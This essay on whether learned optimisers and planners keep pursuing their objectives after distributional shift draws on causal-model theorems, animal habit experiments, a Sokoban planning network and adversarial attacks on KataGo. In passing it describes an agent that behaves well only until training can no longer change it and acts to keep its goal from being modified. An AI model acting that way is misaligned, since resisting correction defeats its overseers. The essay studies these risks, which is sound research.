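A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. Richens and Everitt consider shifts they call local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule, such as by setting it to one value or flipping it. The agent learns which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that intervention.

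The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its answer. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a worked example, presented here with a switch and a lamp in place of its abstract variables. The agent gets a point for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on or off. An experimenter sets the switch to position 0, leaves the lamp alone with probability $q$, and otherwise forces it on. The agent is told $q$. If $p$ is the chance that the lamp is off when left alone, an agent that guesses as well as possible will say "off" only while $qp$ is above one half. So if the experimenter varies $q$ and the agent changes its answer at $q = 5/7$, then $p$ must be 0.7. A similar test with the switch in position 1 gives 0.1. Because the two values differ, the experimenter can conclude from the agent's guesses alone that the switch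 influences the lamp.

Repeating this procedure over all the variables that influence the utility recovers the whole causal structure and its probabilities if the agent is optimal. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, the procedure recovers an approximation whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

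The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under every local intervention on the environment, under random mixtures of them, and when some of its observations are hidden.
- Its decision affects its utility directly, without first changing the environment. This excludes most tasks that take several steps.
- The utility function is known, and no single policy is best under every shift.
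- The environment is not one of a set of finely balanced exceptions, in which a change happens to make no difference to the best decision.

Richens and Everitt assume the agent is told about the shift, which may look like a weakness because real systems have to find out for themselves. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, calls this unnatural because the agent needs a kind of sense organ outside the world it acts in. Richens and Everitt had already argued that coping with a known shift is easier, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary for coping with an unknown one.

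To apply the theorem to the 2019 argument, one can treat the theorem's utility as the internal objective. A learned optimiser that pursues its internal objective well under all these shifts must then contain about as much information as a causal model of everything that affects that objective. Training can't always supply this information. Richens and Everitt point out that a correlation between two variables generally doesn't show which one causes the other, and no agent can learn a model that its training data leave undetermined. So the theorem shows that a world model must meet a demanding condition to survive a shift, but it doesn't support the premise that the model does survive.

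The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches. It concerns only what the agent does, so an enormous table listing a good policy for every shift would meet its conditions. The Alignment Forum critique objects to the term "world model" because an observer's ability to reconstruct a model from behaviour doesn't show that the agent consults one. A broad enough set of heuristics would pass the same test. The theorem identifies causal knowledge as necessary for robustness and gives search no special role.

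The theorem also can't be used to infer what an agent wants, because its proof assumes the utility is already known. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal. For example, the cleaning robot's behaviour in training fits an objective of clean floors and a correct belief about vacuuming just as well as it fits the robot's actual objective and false belief.

Later work has removed several of the restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot moving around a factory. Its method uses optimal policies.

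Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. Their agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible success rate. For each transition, with real probability $P$, they can extract an estimate from the agent's policy that is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

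The method offers the agent a choice between two bets, for example that an action will lead to a certain result at most 20 times in the next 50 attempts, or more than 20 times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The bound implies that even a rather poor agent must carry accurate information about its environment if its goals are long enough. For example, if an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 501 sub-goals, the method estimates a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. In tests in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell as goals got longer, about as the formula predicts, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

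Richens and colleagues add that coping with shifts takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two variables always change together, such as the height of a river and the flow through a turbine. An agent can plan for any goal there without knowing which variable drives the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them. An agent that can follow a wide range of instructions in familiar surroundings may therefore lack the model it needs in unfamiliar ones.

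Two papers from early 2026 extend this result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, finds that an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, though an observer can extract only a less accurate model from it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the test goals. The recovered model covers what will happen if the agent takes an action, but in general not what would have happened on the same occasion had it acted differently. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. Good performance in training is therefore only limited reassurance, since a shift may depend on such a distinction.

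*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told which environment it is in. Suppose two mazes look the same at a junction, but one requires a left turn and the other a right turn. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something different in each maze when it reaches the junction. If nothing it met earlier could have shown which maze it was in, no agent can do that well in both. The memory may only distinguish the two mazes, and recovering how each one works takes further assumptions about what the memory can predict. After an unannounced shift, a planner therefore needs both a model that covers the new situation and some evidence that it is in that situation.

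### Whether the objective still applies

These theorems about shifts keep the list of variables fixed, and Richens and Everitt say that changes to the list don't fit naturally into their framework. Such changes are especially awkward for an internal objective, because the objective is a function of things the world model represents. If the model stops representing those things, or represents them differently, it may be unclear what the objective now favours.

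Peter de Blanc examined an extreme case in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to states or objects in its model of the world, and the agent then replaces that model with a better one. The goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to settle what the goal means before it can plan. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model includes. He proposed matching the states of the two models by how they behave when the agent acts, so that the new states are given the values of the old ones they most resemble.

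The cleaning robot, whose objective is to minimise stuff, could have such a crisis if it acquired a better model in which matter moves around but never disappears. If "stuff" now means mass, no action changes the total, so all plans score the same and the robot has no reason to do anything. If it means volume, the robot should crush things, and if it means the number of separate objects, the robot should glue the furniture together. If the robot uses something like de Blanc's method and looks for whatever still decreases when it vacuums, "stuff" might come to mean loose dirt outside the bag, in which case the robot would go on cleaning. In the old model, vacuuming reduced all four quantities, so the robot's history doesn't favour any of them. The earlier conclusion that a robot with a corrected model stops cleaning assumes that "stuff" means mass.

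A concept can also stop working without any change of theory. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Model splintering* (2020) is about features and concepts that work in one model of the world but break down in another. In one of his examples, a machine that learned to sort blue egg-shaped objects from red cubes is given an object with the colour of one class and the shape of the other, so colour and shape no longer go together as they did in training. Armstrong suggests that a system should detect when this happens and become more cautious, or ask people what they want.

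The red-seeking planner has the same problem. It trained under white light, where red surfaces and red patches in the camera image always coincided. Suppose it now enters a maze with a grey box under a red lamp and a red box in deep shadow. "Seek red things" doesn't determine which box it should go to, because surface colour and image colour no longer match, just as doors and redness no longer matched in the original example.

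One could define the internal objective as the function the evaluator computes. "It still pursues its internal objective" then has a definite meaning after the shift, because the evaluator produces a number for any input. But on that definition the evaluator can't be wrong. If the planner finds a patch of visual noise that gets a higher redness score than any red object, and spends the rest of the episode in front of it, then by this definition it has succeeded perfectly.

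Even then, the claim that a system will robustly pursue whatever its evaluator computes still has some content, because a bad world model can keep the planner from getting results that the evaluator scores highly. But a developer can no longer use the claim to predict what those results will be, and so learns very little from it about what the system will do in a maze with a red lamp.

The claim is more informative if we fix the objective before the shift, in terms that explain the behaviour in training, such as "reach red objects". The planner in front of the noise has then failed to pursue its objective, because its evaluator scored the noise incorrectly. We can use this version of the claim to make predictions, but it can be false, and how often depends on how well the evaluator generalises. The searcher's robustness therefore depends partly on the robustness of the evaluator, which doesn't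 search.

There may be an intermediate possibility, which depends on whether the system corrects itself. Suppose the planner approaches the grey box, sees it from a side the lamp doesn't reach, lowers its score and moves on to the box in the shadow. The earlier score then looks like a mistaken estimate of something the whole system tracks. We would have better grounds to say that its objective was red surfaces and that this objective survived the change of lighting. If the system never revises a score when it gets more evidence, there is less reason to separate the estimate from the thing estimated. We can test whether it makes such revisions, at least in simple cases.

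An objective can be odd or arbitrarily pieced together and still be stable. In an online discussion of agents that follow different rules in different cases, Hubinger argued that an objective made of separate cases could still be quite easy to read off from a system's internals. He was more worried about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the optimisation. If each strongly depends on the other, the objective becomes much harder to identify. He added that humans seem to work this way, so AI systems might too.

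Suppose the red-seeking planner updates its notion of red from the objects it collects. If no red object is in reach, it collects an orange one, which scores highest, and its notion of red shifts towards orange. In the next maze a yellow object scores well, and eventually the planner crosses mazes to reach green ones. At every step it computes its behaviour directly from its current objective, as the 2019 argument requires, and its skill never drops. But its final objective has almost nothing in common with its original one, and its own choices caused the change.

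A planner that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent it, because a future self that collects green objects is a waste by the standard of its present objective. The agent on the small grid reasoned this way when it went to corner A to stop training from changing its goal. But to protect its objective in the same way, the red-seeking planner would need a world model that includes its own evaluator and predicts how that evaluator will respond to objects it hasn't encountered yet.

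## Competent behaviour without search, and how to tell the two apart

The memorised route in the maze was a weak comparison for the planners, because a system following it doesn't respond to its surroundings. Many systems that never compare options do respond to their surroundings, and some reach their targets in situations that nobody prepared them for. If such systems stay competent after a shift, search can't fully explain why planners do.

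### Steering towards a target

Abram Demski distinguishes selection, which compares options, from control, which follows a single path. The 2019 definition of a learned optimiser covers selection but not control. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski doubts that this restriction is right and gives a series of examples that gradually become more like agents.

A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating to correct it. An ordinary thermostat stores its target temperature, but a more complex one could spread its corrections over so many sensors and switches that no single part represented the target. Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this sort, which achieve complicated things with no apparent target stored anywhere. A guided missile can also use a simple world model to track its target. A chess program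 searches, which makes it the first item in this series to count as an optimiser in the 2019 sense. Demski suspects that things become "agent-like" before that stage.

The missile is a hard case for the 2019 argument. It represents a target, predicts where the target will be and acts to reach it. But if it steers by formula, as Demski supposes (while admitting to being unsure about real missiles), it doesn't compare alternatives, so it has no goal by the 2019 definition.

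Suppose the target is 1,200 metres to the north and flying east at 180 metres per second, and the missile flies at 300 metres per second. To keep level with the target, the missile must also move east at 180 metres per second. That leaves $\sqrt{300^2 - 180^2} = 240$ metres per second for moving north, so it hits the target after 5 seconds. The formula gives the heading, about 37° east of north, in a single step. If the target were flying west, the formula would give about 37° west of north, even if nobody had tested that case.

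Hubinger and colleagues expected a learned optimiser to keep pursuing its objective under distributional shift because its behaviour is "directly computed" from that objective. But a guided missile's heading is also directly computed from its target, without any search. Their reason therefore also applies to systems that don't search, which their definition of an optimiser excludes.

The missile's robustness has limits, though. Its formula assumes clear air all the way to the target, so it will fly into a hill that is in the way, whereas a planner with the hill on its map would go round. A heat-seeking missile may also chase a flare that is hotter than the target's engine, even though its steering works perfectly. A controller can therefore fail completely under some shifts and keep steering well under others, though sometimes towards the wrong target.

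Demski similarly concludes that a controller might optimise powerfully for something its designers didn't intend, which could be severe misalignment. This would not involve an explicitly planned betrayal like that of the grid agent, which behaved well only until training could no longer modify it. Demski adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this.

### A lander that follows three rules

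Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI risk, described a system that goes wrong like this with even less machinery than a missile. His example modifies Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which an agent learns to set down a spacecraft. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but in training every pad is also red. The agent might end up with three rules:

- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
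- If the red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If the red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

The agent then arrives somewhere with a blue landing pad and a red crater, and steers competently into the crater. This is goal misgeneralisation without search. The lander is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained real agents that make the same sort of mistake.

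Barnett pointed out that the lander was right about where the red ground was, rather than mistaken about where the pad was, so learning more about the world wouldn't necessarily correct its behaviour.

Barnett called the general design a "switch case agent", after a programming construct that picks one of several instructions. The agent observes the world, decides which of its listed cases applies, runs the routine for that case, and repeats. An agent with only three rules can't do much, but Barnett saw no fundamental limit on how competent such an agent could become, because the routines can be arbitrarily complex. For example, one might prove a theorem and another might compute the fastest route to Paris.

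A commenter objected that computing a route to Paris involves search. He also doubted that an agent without any search could compete, since humans evolved to search over actions when they might have evolved bundles of heuristics. Barnett replied that the routines could include search, because search wasn't the part that failed. A route-finder given the wrong destination still computes the route correctly, and the misaligned part is the outer list of cases that picked the destination.

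Hubinger gave two replies to Barnett. First, he argued that a switch case agent does fit the 2019 framework, as an optimiser whose objective is determined by a switch statement. An objective doesn't have to be smooth or uniform. Second, he argued that small examples may well show competence without search, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to need optimisation. He said he remained "pretty uncertain" about the second point.

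Barnett objected that the first reply makes it too easy to count as having an objective. Suppose someone tells a person to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to say that this person is following an instruction with two cases than that they are maximising the probability of being a doctor in heads-worlds and a lawyer in tails-worlds, though one can say either. One can also say that a calculator maximises the probability of producing whatever its source code makes it produce. Barnett thought the difference mattered in practice, because inspecting a network for an objective that a search consults would miss an agent like the lander.

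We can judge such a redescription by whether it predicts anything that the rules don't already spell out. "It maximises the output of its own code" predicts nothing new about the calculator, whereas "it seeks red ground" predicts roughly where the lander will come down from starting positions it never met in training. But that prediction fails if a mechanic connects the two thrusters the wrong way round. The lander's rules then push it away from the red ground, and it keeps following them because it never checks what its actions achieve. A planner that knew about the swap would reverse its commands. "It seeks red ground" is therefore a good description of the lander when the scenery changes, but only as long as its actions still have the same effects.

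Hubinger's second reply is the stronger one. He accepts that a system of rules can competently pursue the wrong goal, and denies only that it can do so across enough different situations to be dangerous. Barnett partly concedes this in his answer to the competence worry, because his more powerful agents get some of their power from routines that search. But even those agents fit poorly with the 2019 account, in which the objective that explains the system's behaviour is the one its search uses. The route-finder's objective is a short journey, which doesn't explain why the agent was going to Paris.

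### Whether training would pay for search

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge compares direct optimisers, which solve each problem as it arises, with amortised ones, which apply a learned mapping, supposing both have unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem. The amortised one would find the best possible estimate of what solutions look like, given the examples it learned from, which would differ from the best solution if none of those examples was good.

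Millidge therefore expects the two to behave differently after a shift. With enough computation, a direct optimiser can do things arbitrarily unlike anything it did before. An amortised system should mostly stay close to its earlier behaviour, and Millidge thinks developers could, at least in theory, characterise how it will act in new situations before they release it. However, the missile's steering formula is also a fixed mapping that someone worked out in advance, and it works for any target speed below the missile's own because it captures the geometry of the problem. How well an amortised system performs in new situations depends on whether it learned something more like a formula or a table of past answers.

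Millidge guesses that advanced systems, like humans, will be mostly amortised, with some direct optimisation added. A network that computes each output in a fixed number of steps has little room for a search tree, but search could also spread over many outputs, each feeding into the next. Millidge treats a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers as doing a very basic kind of planning. Language models now often write long reasoning before they act, so the limit on a single output restricts them less than it used to.

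In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objects to the argument that training favours search because search can be the shorter program. He says it confuses two kinds of simplicity. The usual measure of a program's complexity is the length of its shortest description, regardless of how long the program runs. Bogosort, which repeatedly shuffles cards until they are in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different cards.

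Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation whose size the developers have already fixed. Vendrov's example has 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation or memory the network uses to generate and check options is unavailable for improving its policy. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent favours short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for this loss.

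He allows for exceptions. Some tasks, such as randomly generated mazes, have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so a network loses little by searching. (The network that appears to plan its moves in Sokoban was trained on puzzles that may well be of this kind.) Future training methods may also put more pressure on networks to be compact, as the limited size of the genome did in human evolution.

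A more important caveat is that Vendrov's argument is only about search. Gradient descent might still favour control systems, including ones that represent the outcome they steer towards. If he is right, a trained system that competently pursues the wrong thing is more likely to resemble the missile than the chess program.

In the comments, John Wentworth disputed what Vendrov meant by "search". For Wentworth, a search process is anything that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing possible actions and checking their consequences is the crudest way to do this. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions. Vendrov would call that "not very search-like", and he pointed to Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method that solves linear equations without trying any candidates.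 Checking thousands of options takes a lot of computation, which is a good reason to doubt that networks learn crude search, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they learn general problem-solving. Wentworth took the original argument to be about general problem-solving.

Real systems fall at many points between the extremes. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level, and Vendrov thinks it very likely doesn't search like this. He found AlphaZero's network harder to classify when it plays without the search. It may not compare options, but it learned by imitating the results of a search, and Vendrov wondered whether it might go wrong in new situations the way a searcher does.

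### The test with the lever

Psychologists have a behavioural test for a closely related distinction, between an animal acting out of habit and acting because of the outcome it expects. They train the animal to earn an outcome, change how much it values that outcome, and watch whether its behaviour changes before it has had any new practice.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but delivered no food.

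The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they worked for pressed the lever less. They couldn't have learned this from the lever, because pressing it had never produced anything they disliked. The aversion alone can't explain it either, since the other group had one too, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have combined two things they learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now nasty. A second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each training session, gave the same result.

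Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain such results with two ways of estimating what an action is worth. One is *tree search*, which works back from predicted outcomes:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the value of a final state is the reward found there. Suppose pressing the lever always delivers a pellet to a food tray, and eating the pellet is worth 1. Then going to the tray is worth 1, so pressing the lever is also worth 1. Once illness has made the pellet worth 0, the same calculation gives 0 for pressing the lever.

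The other way is *caching*, which stores only the final number for each action. The cache entry "press lever: 1" contains nothing about pellets, so it stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and gets a pellet it dislikes. The rat gets no pellets during the test, so it can't learn their new value this way.

The same rats can show both patterns. After moderate training, devaluing the food reduces lever pressing, but after extensive training with one lever and one food it no longer does. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Going to the tray, which is closer to the food than lever pressing is, also remains sensitive, though the evidence for this is somewhat weaker.

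Daw and colleagues propose that the brain makes both estimates and uses whichever is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because any new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it, but each further step of search adds error. A cache learns slowly, but reading a value from it adds no error. Practice therefore favours the cache, most of all for actions several steps from the reward. A second action and a second food spread the experience more thinly, which favours search. Simulations built on this rule reproduced the pattern in the rats. The two methods also depend on different brain regions. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

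Hubinger and colleagues also expected variety to favour search, but the resemblance is limited. The rats apparently had both systems from the start, and the theory of Daw and colleagues is about which one controls behaviour, so it doesn't predict which one gradient descent would build.

The two systems may also be less separate than the 2005 theory assumed. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that people's choices in a multi-step task reflected both kinds of value. A brain signal they had expected to reflect only the cached values also reflected both, in about the same proportions as the choices. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* concludes that much more work is needed on how the brain settles disagreements between the two systems.

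### Running the test on a trained network

In some ways a network is a better subject than a rat. Experimenters can give one copy the information that an outcome has lost its value, withhold it from another, and know that the two were identical beforehand. Animal researchers have to compare similar groups or test the same animal twice. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes of access to the flavour it had worked for and once after 45 minutes with a different flavour.

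It is harder to decide what to devalue. Illness changes something that matters to the rat, but changing the training objective has no effect on a network that has stopped learning. Suppose an experimenter tells the red-seeking planner that red doors no longer earn a reward. The planner would still search for the best route to a red door and take it, and the experimenter would mistake this for a habit. To devalue the right outcome, the experimenter would first need to know the planner's internal objective, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

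Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing what an action leads to while leaving the outcomes themselves alone. The visible wall in the maze was a test of this kind, and so was the altered multiplication tool that Lv and colleagues gave their agents. The system needs to get the information before it acts, so that it doesn't have to learn from its own failures.

If the behaviour changes at once, the system isn't just replaying a stored response, but it may still not be searching. The missile changes course as soon as its target turns, without comparing any options. A network that has practised in thousands of mazes with walls may have learned to turn left when it sees one, so that the wall is just another input to a fixed mapping. Broader training makes this explanation harder to exclude, because a convincing test needs a kind of change that the training didn't cover. Adams and Dickinson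 could be fairly sure that their rats had never before had to stop pressing a lever because its pellets made them ill. An equally unfamiliar situation is much harder to find for a model that has learned from a large part of the internet.

Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous. Daw and colleagues note that programs commonly search part of the way and then use cached values for the rest. AlphaGo is built in much the same way. Suppose a system at the lever looks one step ahead, predicts a pellet in the tray and looks up the cached value of that situation, which is still 1. It presses the lever because that value is out of date, even though it did search.

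The system may also not have learned that the outcome has lost its value. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Straight afterwards, half of them received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, without sugar, the rats in the first group did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also cut back on the first action. Without that taste, a rat can seem to be acting from habit simply because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the sugar.

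Telling the subject about the change may create the opposite problem. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training. One possible explanation it gives for an early failure is that the experimenters devalued the outcome by instruction, and the instruction may have led people to think about their goals. Similarly, a language model that reads "this tool now does something else" may plan more carefully than it would if it had to notice the change itself.

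For the 2019 argument, how a system behaves after a shift may matter more than the mechanism behind it. Mikulik wanted a way to distinguish these systems by behaviour alone, and this test provides a rough, graded one. If a system adjusts at once to many kinds of unfamiliar change, we have good reason to expect it to stay competent after a shift, whether by search or by a very good set of formulas. But the evidence covers only the behaviour and the changes that someone has tested, since the same rat can press a lever out of habit and still go to the food tray because it wants the food.

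Determining whether search produces a competent behaviour requires evidence from inside the system. Neuroscientists got such evidence by damaging parts of the brain and seeing which kind of behaviour survived. In a neural network, researchers can alter a suspected plan while the network is running and see whether its actions change to match.

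## Experiments on planners outside their training distribution

Researchers can test whether a planner stays competent in new conditions, but the result means little unless they also know how the planner chooses its moves. The best-understood case is a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

### A network that learned to plan

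In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied whether a network could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. It trained only on levels that were 10×10 grids with four boxes and four targets. Its memory has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the level. The network updates each square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move.

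After reinforcement learning, the network solved 99% of new levels of the same kind, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether the network did better with more time. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it had previously pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

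The copy also tended to walk in a circle before it touched any box, although every step incurs a small penalty. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. Training had apparently favoured the delay because it leaves more time for computation before an irreversible push.

### What the plans look like inside

Extra time could also help a network that doesn't plan, so the stronger evidence of planning comes from the network's memory. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read that memory one square at a time. The probes predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Across the whole board, these predictions form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

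To check that the routes drive behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. They edited the memory to mark the short way as unused and point towards the long one. When they edited the agent's own walking route, it solved the level the long way in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. For box routes the figure was 56–81%. Random edits of similar size worked at most about a third of the time.

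Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The memory consists of 96 *channels*, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A high number on a square in one of these *path channels* means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the plan can include two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

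The network builds a route in stages:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short fragments of route next to them.
2. Other weights copy each fragment one square further in the same direction. Weaker weights copy it round a corner, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.
3. A wall produces a negative number. The copying weights carry this number back along the route, which erases the last few squares and lets an alternative turn take over.
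4. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Edits to the channels for box and agent movements changed the agent's next action as intended 88% of the time. In one level, they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

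The copying weights encode where a push moves a box, so they contain part of a world model that nobody supplied. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and weights.

### More boxes, new walls and bigger levels

When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes to as many as seven on a grid of the usual size, the network's performance fell by only 3.5%. A smaller version of the same design dropped by 18.5%, and the published figure for the agent with built-in simulation was a 34% drop.

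Bush and colleagues also examined the network's plans in more unusual levels. In their examples, the network planned sensible routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels with no player. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network replaced it with another route. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the network succeeds. In some of the levels without a player, it formed a plan and later lost it, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

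It was harder to test the network on larger levels because its output layer accepts only a 10×10 memory. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a much simpler readout, which chose the same action as the original about 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. They left the rest of the network unchanged and tested it on a public collection of levels. It solved 64 of the 484 levels (13%) that were larger than 10×10 in both directions, and 221 of the 486 (45%) that were no larger than the training levels. Size probably explains only part of that difference, because the larger levels can also have more boxes and longer solutions.

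A cleaner test used long zig-zag corridors, which are easy to solve but require a long route. The patched network solved them up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however much thinking time it had.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain that the numbers representing a route fade as it gets longer, so on a large level the route stops growing after 10 to 15 squares. If, as a simplification, each copying step passes on 80% of a number, only about 1% is left after 20 squares. If the copying weights are 1.2 times as strong, each step passes on 96%, and 44% is left after 20 squares. If they are 1.4 times as strong, each step passes on 112%, so numbers grow with distance and bad routes no longer die out.

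The real network behaved roughly like this. With the weights that update its memory scaled up by 1.2, it solved zig-zags up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of a level with a dead end, which it had previously managed only at 20×20. (Taufeeque and colleagues are inconsistent about the factor. Their main text credits the 40×40 solution to a factor of 1.4, but their appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and shows a run at 1.4 going round in a loop.)

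| Change | Help from researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to seven boxes on the usual grid | None | 3.5% loss |
| Walls that appear later, or no player | None | Sensible routes in the published examples |
| Larger levels from a public collection | New output layer | 64 of 484 solved |
| Zig-zag corridors | New output layer | Solved up to 15×15 |
| Longer zig-zags and the 40×40 dead end | New output layer and stronger weights | Zig-zags solved up to 25×25, and the 40×40 level solved |

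The network could plan for extra boxes and changed walls without help, and its planning machinery worked on somewhat larger grids once it had an output layer that fitted them. Its most telling failure was in long corridors. Boxes moved as before, and the network still started routes from boxes and targets, but the search failed because training had made the copying weights only as strong as a small board requires. The 2019 argument assumes that the search still works after a shift, but here a change in length alone broke it.

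### Whether the network is a learned optimiser

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not work by generating several plans, predicting the value of each and picking the best. They looked for a number that represented the value of a plan and didn't find one. How much thinking time the network needed also didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They allowed that the network might be searching in some way they had not thought of.

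A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues had a much fuller account of the mechanism and presented the same network as proof that learned optimisers exist. They described a learned optimiser as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. This is looser than the 2019 definition, which requires search and an internal objective.

By that stricter standard the network is a borderline case, though it arguably passes. It holds several competing routes at the same time, drops those that run into walls and keeps one of the rest. It therefore compares options, though these are mostly fragments of plans and the comparison happens square by square. The evidence for an objective is weaker. Routes start from targets and are kept if they connect a box to one, so "get boxes to targets" is a fair description of what the process selects for. But nobody has found a place where the network computes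 how good a whole plan would be.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a small gap between this internal criterion and the training objective. Training penalised every step, which favours short routes. The network's path channels don't measure length, but the network usually takes the shorter route because both routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first.

In ordinary play, the rule "take the route that connects first" agrees with the training objective nearly all the time, so the researchers needed an artificial situation to tell the two apart. They wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a stronger signal. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, the network chose the short one.

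### A Go program that loses to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a search procedure written by its developers rather than learned. As in AlphaGo, a trained network guides the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who is winning. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The rules of Go are also built in, so the program can compute exactly what any move does to the board. A strange position can cause errors only in the network's output, because the search procedure, the rules and the objective of winning are fixed.

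Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. This opponent was weak enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting the network to pass too early, when the opponent was ahead under the rules in force. A little search helped KataGo. When KataGo used 8 visits, the opponent won 88% or 15% of games, depending on the opponent's own search method.

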